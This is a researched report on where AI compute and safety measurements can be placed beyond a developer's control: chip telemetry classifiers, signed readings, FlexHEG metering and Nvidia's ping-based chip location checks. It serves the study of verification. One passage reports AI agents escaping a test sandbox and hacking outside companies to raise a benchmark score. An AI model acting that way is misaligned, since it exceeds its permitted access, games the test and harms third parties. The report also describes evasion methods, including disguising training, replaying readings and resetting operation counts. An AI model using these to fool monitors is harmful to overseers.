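# Where AI Oversight Measurements Can Be Placed Beyond the Developer's Reach

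## What puts a measurement out of the developer's reach

AI companies train and run their largest models in data centres that few outsiders enter. Regulators, auditors and competitors want to know how much computation went into a model, how it scored on safety tests, and whether the version on sale is the version that was tested. Mostly they have to rely on numbers that the company reads off its own machines and reports. Researchers, chip makers and a few developers have tried to move such measurements to places where the company cannot alter them unnoticed. In this report, the *operator* is the party that runs the hardware, usually the developer or its cloud provider. The *verifier* is the outside party that wants to check the operator's statements.

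Under the European Union's AI Act, a model's legal classification depends heavily on one self-reported number, its training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), explains that Article 51 classes a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" as a systemic risk, and presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider may contest the classification by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no such risk. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in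 new regulatory guidelines*.

The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025 include an annex on training compute, which the provider calculates. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes two permitted methods, one based on hardware use and one on the model's architecture, each with a 30% error margin. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips reached. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of peak, perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The architecture method usually uses a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or fragment of a word. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes just over the threshold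 of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Every factor in both sums comes from the provider's own records. The 30% margin also means that a provider could report 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which would put it above the threshold instead of below it.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With so few people, it will probably start its checks from the figures providers send in. The AI Act is also still changing, since legislators amended it in 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in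 October 2026, shows it taking full effect only in 2028.

Test results have the same weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, because companies "grading their own homework" has gone badly in many other industries.

### From the chip to the served model

Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips can be counted, a government can withhold them, and only a few companies own enough of them to matter. Compute can be measured at several levels, and the measurements reveal very different things.

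The lowest level is the AI chip, which records *telemetry* (readings of its own power draw, memory use and utilisation). Several chips share a server, where a verifier could read the power supply's draw, the version of the built-in software and the parts' serial numbers. Cables connect the servers into a cluster. A network tap, a device that copies traffic without disturbing it, could record the volume and timing of traffic on these cables, which could help to distinguish one job spread over thousands of chips from thousands of small jobs. The building that houses the cluster has an electricity meter and a cooling plant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. The cluster in the calculation above is about that size, so a data centre at the limit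 of reliable satellite detection could cross the EU's threshold in about a month.

The training software holds the most information: the code, the data, a log of which job used which chips, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. These are all files on the operator's disks, so they are also the easiest to edit. The last place to measure is the served model, which customers reach over the internet. A tester can score its answers but learns little about how the developer made it or whether the same model will answer tomorrow.

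Measurements taken lower in the computing stack are generally harder to fake but reveal less. A power meter can show that ten thousand chips were busy all month, but not what they were doing.

### Who can corrupt a reading

At every level, the value of a reading depends on who controls the sensor, who controls the path the reading travels, who supplies the reference the verifier compares it with, and who chooses what gets measured.

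The sensor is the obvious place to cheat. An operator that buys, calibrates and installs its own power meter can make it read low from the first day. Chip telemetry has a subtler version of this problem, because the operator administers both the machine and the software that reports the counters.

An accurate sensor does little good if its readings pass through the operator's systems. A meter may feed a database maintained by the operator's staff, who can change, delay or drop entries. Cryptographic signatures applied inside the sensor prevent undetected changes, but they don't stop readings from going missing, so the verifier also needs to know how many to expect.

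The reference against which a measurement is compared gets less attention than it deserves. To interpret a month's electricity use, a verifier needs to estimate how much the declared work, the computation the operator says it ran, should have consumed. Suppose the chips ran at 45% of peak, but the operator persuades the verifier that the metered electricity use corresponds to 35%. Then 22% of the computation has no declared purpose, yet the declared work still appears to account for all the electricity. Interpreting a test score likewise requires a pass mark and knowledge of which model took the test.

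Choice is the hardest of the four to police, because even a perfect instrument on one cluster measures nothing on the others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.

### The basic tools

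A *tamper-resistant* device is hard to alter, even for someone with physical access. The chip in a bank card, for instance, holds a secret key that the cardholder cannot extract. Altering a *tamper-evident* device leaves a trace that an inspection will find, as with the numbered seal on a household electricity meter. Tamper evidence is usually cheaper, but it only works if someone inspects the device.

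A *hash commitment* is a short fingerprint of a file, handed over in advance so that any later change to the file can be detected. A developer might give a regulator the fingerprint of a model on the day training ends. If the regulator receives the model six months later and a single parameter differs, the fingerprints will not match. The commitment does not show whether the developer fingerprinted the right file to begin with.

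*Attestation* is a statement about which software a machine is running, signed with a key held in the machine's hardware. For example, a server might sign a statement that it started with an approved version of a logging program, and the verifier would check the signature against the chip maker's public records. This moves some of the trust from the operator to the chip maker. A secure enclave is an encrypted part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and it relies on attestation to show outsiders what is running inside it.

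*Re-execution* means running a sample of the declared work again to see whether the results match. The operator hands over two checkpoints and the data used to train from one to the other. The verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps on its own machines and checks whether it arrives at the later one.

These tools correspond fairly well to the first three questions. Seals and hardened casings protect the sensor, signatures and commitments protect the path, and re-execution gives the verifier its own reference. No comparable tool exists for the choice of what gets measured, so the verifier itself has to pick the sample from a list of chips that it has some reason to believe is complete.

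### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest overview of the proposals. The study was led from the research organisation RAND and draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews. It deals with treaties and with states determined to conceal violations, so its standard is stricter than most domestic regulators would need. It covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

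A verifier must check that the operator's declared uses of compute are accurate and comply with the rules. It must also check that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Six largely independent layers of verification could each contribute to these checks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
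| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips; analysis looks for mismatches with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and the like give an expected total of computation; secured machines check that the declared work is reproducible and adds up to it | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
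| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a narrow, non-public channel for reporting violations, and reasons to use it | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

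Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that stacking the layers covers the weak points of each. They outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they found. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready. The on-chip and off-chip layers, they say, will probably stay open to circumvention until research and infrastructure progress substantially. For example, nobody yet has a reliable general method for predicting the power signature of a given workload, which is another case of the reference problem.

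Other authors seem to lean toward the same view. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, including Baker and colleagues'. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification mechanisms both on the chip and outside it, and three include re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the monitoring of known facilities to keep working even if dangerous models come to need much less compute. They expect efforts to find hidden facilities to fail first.

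Baker and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Even if a verifier proved that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, that number could still be a poor guide to whether the model is dangerous.

### Why demand rose in 2026

Most of these ideas predate 2026, but in that year some of the companies they would constrain began asking for them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

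The same month, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not exist. Verification is an obvious candidate for such a tool, because a company that holds back has to be able to see that its rivals are holding back too.

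Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, drew that connection in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without human involvement), and pacing across the industry. Amodei still rejected a pause. He also wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, since one defecting company is enough to put the public at risk, as reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*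 (Stanton, 2026).

Stanton notes that his own company, Anthropic, says it waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve later models. To confirm that, an outsider would need to know when training ended and what the model did for the next two weeks, and both facts are in Anthropic's records. Embedded evaluators can ask to see those records, but seeing them doesn't establish that they are complete.

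Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made the most concrete proposal of that November. Each company would log every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities, and publish the shares for an independent auditor to verify. In their illustrative disclosure, research and development on capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. They concede that the line between the two kinds of research is hard to define, and the company would classify its own jobs first. They also name the most obvious way to evade any pacing rule, which is to break it on some of the chips and hide or misreport what those chips did. An auditor would have little to check the company's log against without a second count from a source the company does not control.

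## Counters on the chip: telling training from other work

The chip itself is the nearest place to look for a second count. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and an Nvidia GPU constantly measures its own power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Programs can read these measurements by calling functions in the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). According to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide*, programs can also use NVML to manage a GPU, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi is built on it.

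GPU utilisation is easy to misread. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in a sample period during which at least one kernel, a small program sent to the GPU, was running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A kernel that uses only a small part of the chip therefore produces a reading of 100% if it runs for the whole period. The EU's hardware method for estimating training compute instead requires the share of its peak arithmetic speed that the chip reached. A chip with a utilisation of 100% could be running at 40% of its peak speed or at 4%.

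Performance counters are closer to what a regulator wants, because they count events inside the processor. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Reading them in detail can greatly slow the job being monitored. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite an earlier monitoring system that read them through a debugging tool and added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so that a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

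As a compromise, Nvidia also offers a newer set of NVML metrics for GPUs of the H100's generation and later, described in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026). The counters behind them run continuously, so the metrics miss no spikes in activity, but samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart and users cannot retrieve the raw counts.

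### An experiment on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much a verifier could learn from the coarse telemetry alone. They recorded nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. None of these signals reveals a model's code, parameters or training data, and collecting them did not measurably slow the work.

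The nine GPU models ranged from a laptop's RTX 4050, with 6 gigabytes of memory, to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192. Six of the nine were data-centre chips. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs, inference (using a finished model to produce answers) for 352, and other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining for 185. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

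The classifier is a random forest, an algorithm that combines the outputs of many decision trees, here 400. It reduces each window of telemetry, usually 30 seconds long, to 166 statistics. Many of these describe change over time, such as how memory use grows or whether power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Averages alone would not have been enough, because in a separate test on an H100, 35% of 286 non-training configurations had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training.

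Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a GPU was training. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. At that false alarm rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips that only served customers would produce about 300 false alarms in every 30-second window. A regulator could reduce these by raising the threshold for an alarm, though it would then miss more training. It could also wait for repeated alarms from the same chip, but that would not help much if the errors came from particular kinds of inference that run all day.

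The classifier did even better on undisguised work. Trained on data from all nine GPU models, it made no mistakes on new runs. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld a workload from its training data and tested it on that workload, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

When a classifier was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, its accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and 99.8% or 99.4% for the B200 (the paper gives both figures). Classifiers trained on only one consumer GPU did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would presumably collect data from many models, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. But many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so the classifier had probably trained on most of the workloads it met on the unseen chip, and a new chip running a new workload would be a harder test.

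### Disguised workloads

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and retrained the classifier on the results. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

A classifier trained only on ordinary work was unreliable against disguised training, with detection rates from 0% to 100% depending on the disguise. Once it had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. A real evader would not supply examples, so the better test is a disguise the classifier has never seen. Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time from the classifier's training and found an average accuracy of 95.2% on disguises designed without knowledge of its internals. In the hardest round, where the evader could study the previous version of the classifier, accuracy on unseen disguises ranged from 43% to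 87%, so the classifier missed more than half of the training that used the most effective disguise.

They conclude that the defender has the advantage. Their best evidence is that the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, even when it had not seen the disguise before. Frontier models always train on many GPUs, and the traffic between chips gives the classifier more information.

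Rahman and Tajdari also argue from physics that an evader can spread out the extra energy training uses but can't remove it. Training involves a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an answer. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. This argument seems less decisive than they suggest, because a verifier who reads only telemetry doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. Three times the energy could just as well mean that the chip served three times as many customers. Hiding training among other work slows the training down, but they leave to future research how much speed an evader with inside knowledge would lose.

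The experiments were also small by the standards of frontier AI. The largest used one server with eight GPUs and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. All the chips were Nvidia's, and the evaders did not rewrite the low-level code that runs on the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users among the workloads they did not test. This gap matters because a large AI company's chips spend much of their time on such inference.

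Even a perfect classifier would show only whether a workload was training. It would not count operations toward the EU's threshold, and it could not confirm the shares in the disclosure that Larsen and Dean propose, because research on AI capabilities includes a lot of inference. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers get more capability from computation after training.

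### The operator reads the counters

These accuracy figures hold only if the readings are genuine, but the readings reach the verifier through software that the operator manages. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job while a hidden job runs. Improving the classifier would not reveal this, so they measured the current in the GPU's power cable with their own probe.

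Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about the hardware in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They write that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

How much this matters depends on who is evading. A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud provider controls its own programs but not the host machine, so an honest provider can read the counters itself and use Rahman and Tajdari's method without new hardware. A developer that owns its data centre controls everything between the sensor and the verifier, so the classifier can be applied only to the readings the developer hands over.

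Monfared and colleagues tried to do without the counters. In their scheme, the verifier sends the GPU a computational puzzle and times the answer. In one puzzle, the GPU multiplies two large matrices generated from a fresh random number and a timestamp, so the operator cannot compute the answer in advance. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, but the verifier can use a random vector to check the product in about 6 × 10⁸ operations, some 3,000 times fewer. The verifier repeats this over many rounds and compares the average time with a limit. If the GPU is busy with undeclared work, its answers should arrive late.

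The puzzles use power and chip time. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proof. A late answer suggests that the GPU was busy, but not necessarily with training a model. A prompt answer doesn't show which chip produced it.

### Signing the readings

Rahman and Tajdari say the chip would need three protections for telemetry to work against its owner. The monitoring program must read the counters from a source the operator cannot alter, such as a protected part of the chip's firmware (its built-in software). The chip must sign the readings before they leave it. The monitoring program must also start under secure boot, which refuses to run software without an approved signature. Without this check, the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

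O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how the signing would work. Each chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one in a protected module. The verifier receives the public key before measurements begin. The chip signs each measurement with its private key, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and wasn't changed on the way. The verifier can also include a new random number in each request, which the chip has to sign along with the reading, so that a replayed reading can be recognized by its old number.

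Some of the necessary parts already exist in the H100, which has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, secure boot, and the ability to attest to its own configuration. But as Ansari notes, Nvidia built these features to protect customers who share a cloud. They do not defend the GPU against someone with physical access to it. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken Nvidia's confidential-computing mode at low cost, and note that Nvidia explicitly says the mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

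Signatures also don't help with chips that send no readings. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want verifiers to be able to determine which chips belong to a cluster. They warn that an operator could still divide its work among several data centres or cloud providers.

### Metering the computation

Signed telemetry would still consist of watts and percentages. On-chip compute metering would count arithmetic operations, the unit the EU's threshold uses. Ansari compares three designs.

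The cheapest option would adapt the chip's existing performance counters. Ansari considers it the weakest option against a determined operator, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. It might suit domestic regulation of companies that cooperate.

Another design, by James Petrie, scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance of computation that shrinks with use. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the part of the chip it controls until a new licence arrives, so the design can limit computation as well as measure it. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once the blocks also have to resist attacks such as deliberate voltage disturbances.

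Ansari's third design puts the measurement in a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" that monitors it inside a secure enclosure, a physical casing that protects both from tampering. The design would be open source, so that an operator could check it for spyware and a verifier could check it for loopholes. The guarantee processor could test the operator's work against a rule and release only a signed statement that the work complied, which would keep the model and its data private.

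In *Part II*, the project's technical volume, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour a design in which the guarantee processor sits on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip. The processor can then treat the chip as a black box and recompute a random sample of its results to check that the chip did what the operator declared. They suggest a processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to double-check one of the chip's 192 computing units.

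Counting the operations behind a model is hard when thousands of chips exchange results. Petrie and Aarne's method first switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each chip's guarantee processor then starts a log at zero. Whenever a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches the log, which lists every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each performed. The receiving chip's guarantee processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.

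The itemised list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's operations, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

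An operator could get around this method by importing the results of an earlier training run as if they were ordinary data, which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors vouch for incoming data, or that the system delay its use. They calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by chaining runs together. Each guarantee processor also needs a count of the operations its own chip performed, perhaps from the performance counters or the power draw, so those readings need protection too.

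A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. Chips also fail, and every repair is an opportunity to tamper. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough for checking past work. To enforce limits on future work, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently when someone broke in.

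### Maturity and cost

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates each of 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D", or "speculative". "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Signed telemetry has no entry of its own, and the closest entry is remote attestation.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Published estimates of cost or time |
|---|---|---|
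| Classifying workloads from telemetry | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term against evasion | No measurable slowdown with NVML (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| Remote attestation | Near-term using commercial features; requires R&D to resist states with physical access | Part of the hardware is already in the H100 (Ansari) |
| On-chip compute metering | Requires R&D | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread (cited by Ansari) |
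| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | $10–100 million for an outside team; 2–4 years if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) |

When Ansari wrote, nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later, and their results make "near-term" look reasonable for cloud customers. For operators that own their chips, the classifier can't be used until the signed readings it depends on are available.

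Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. A company trying to avoid reporting requirements will mostly look for software flaws, and existing techniques can address many of them. A state could open up a chip in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find the traces. Ansari worries more about a state planting a back door during design or manufacture, because it would be in every chip.

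Existing telemetry costs almost nothing by comparison. Nine four-byte readings a second from each of 100,000 GPUs come to about 300 gigabytes a day, which would fit on a laptop's drive. The main expense would be paying people to collect workloads, retrain the classifier and investigate its alarms.

Developing FlexHEG would be something like a medium-sized chip project. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years just to design the guarantee processor, and about 24 more for a system that records and checks what the AI chip computes. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of roughly 3% of its computing power. Their rough guess is that developers would not find an extra cost of 1–2% burdensome, or 5% if regulation required the hardware.

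Time is probably the bigger obstacle. If FlexHEG has to be built into the AI chips themselves, Petrie and Aarne expect manufacturers to need one to four years to change their designs, and older chips to remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build by 2030. They estimate that even if chip makers had started work when the report came out in April 2025, chips without FlexHEG would drop out of frontier development between the start of 2029 and early 2033.

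## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: location checks run by the chip maker

FlexHEG is still years from use, but Nvidia already takes a simpler measurement by estimating the location of some of the chips it has sold. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to run Fleet Intelligence, a software tool that reports on their GPUs. A neocloud is a company that rents GPUs to outside customers.

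The aim is to catch smugglers. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these controls, but it has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

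Location checks could help a verifier build the complete list of chips to sample from, but they don't measure how much each chip computed.

### From optional service to requirement

Reuters made the tool public on 10 December 2025 in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). According to TechInformed's summary of that report, customers would install the software themselves, and it could estimate which country a chip was in. Nvidia stressed that month that the service was optional and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It made the tool generally available in May 2026, free to customers, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

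Nvidia then made monitoring less optional for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, which had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department issued a rule in mid-November restricting chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries. Nvidia's announcement came two weeks later.

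Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, though that count includes other makers' chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still where they are allowed to be.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia announced no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for operators that refuse. Customers are to use the tool to prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see the data at other times. Reuters covered the announcement the same day and described the tool as technology to stop the illegal diversion of high-end chips.

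### Turning travel time into distance

Nvidia did not explain in its announcement how the tool locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and the delay in the servers' messages. Researchers call the use of message delay ping-based location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version that combines a signed chip identity with a measurement of message travel time.

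The verifier needs "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. The landmark times the round trip. As with signed telemetry, the signature identifies the chip, and the new number rules out a replayed answer.

The elapsed time then sets a limit on the distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore receives the answer after 4 milliseconds, the message spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre. This rules out Shenzhen, but the chip could still be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or part of Sumatra.

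Other landmarks repeat the measurement, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes systems with a dozen or more landmarks. The overlap is never as small as a single address, because cables don't run in straight lines, routers delay messages, and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius.

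This error can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains that if an operator slows an answer down, the extra delay widens the area in which the chip might be. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is congested.

Delay-based checks are less precise than GPS, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends them because they are harder to falsify and still precise enough for export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation puts their median accuracy at about 60 miles, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* puts it at about 50. Both organisations support legislation that would require location checks.

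### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which took the figure from another news report. At that accuracy, the method cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Even the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is within 20 miles of central Singapore. Mainland China is far outside that range, however, and export officials care most about whether chips are there.

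In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise explained the findings of the study he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They compared five ways to locate a chip: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network mapping and pings. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

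To compare the two that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, probably because another ping costs almost nothing once the landmarks are running, while every inspection needs people on site. Transformer puts the cost of a ping-based system at under $1 million. However, the scenarios could all rest on the same mistaken assumption, and Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations. He recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

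Fleet Intelligence might not pass CSET's test. Nvidia describes it largely as a tool for tracking a fleet's inventory and health, and inventory tools failed on security. Attestation could make up for this by tying each report to a particular chip. But Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* says the tool supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation the verifier relies more on software running on the operator's machine.

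The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate from outside CSET that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Feldgoise says that indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which provide a minimum for the amount of smuggling. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, Feldgoise adds, have built statistical models on such evidence. Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with different plausible values for the unknowns.

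The most important unknown is the share of smuggling that goes undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if that share is half, and ten times if it is 90%.

CSET's case for location checks does not require them to stop all of this. Feldgoise expects them to give BIS leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and to make smuggling more expensive. He calls the amount of smuggling that the added cost would deter "unknowable".

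### What a location leaves out

The method works only on chips that respond to the location check, and a smuggler can prevent a response by keeping a chip off the internet. Nvidia's requirement also covers only neoclouds, so it doesn't apply to other companies that buy chips. For example, AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

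A missing report is informative if the verifier knows which chips should be reporting. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Megaspeed says that verifiable evidence does not support the assertions in such reports. With a complete chip registry and regular location checks, a regulator could detect a gap of that size without relying on journalists. IAPS recommends combining delay-based checks with a central registry for similar reasons. The registry could start from Nvidia's sales records, but Feldgoise points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

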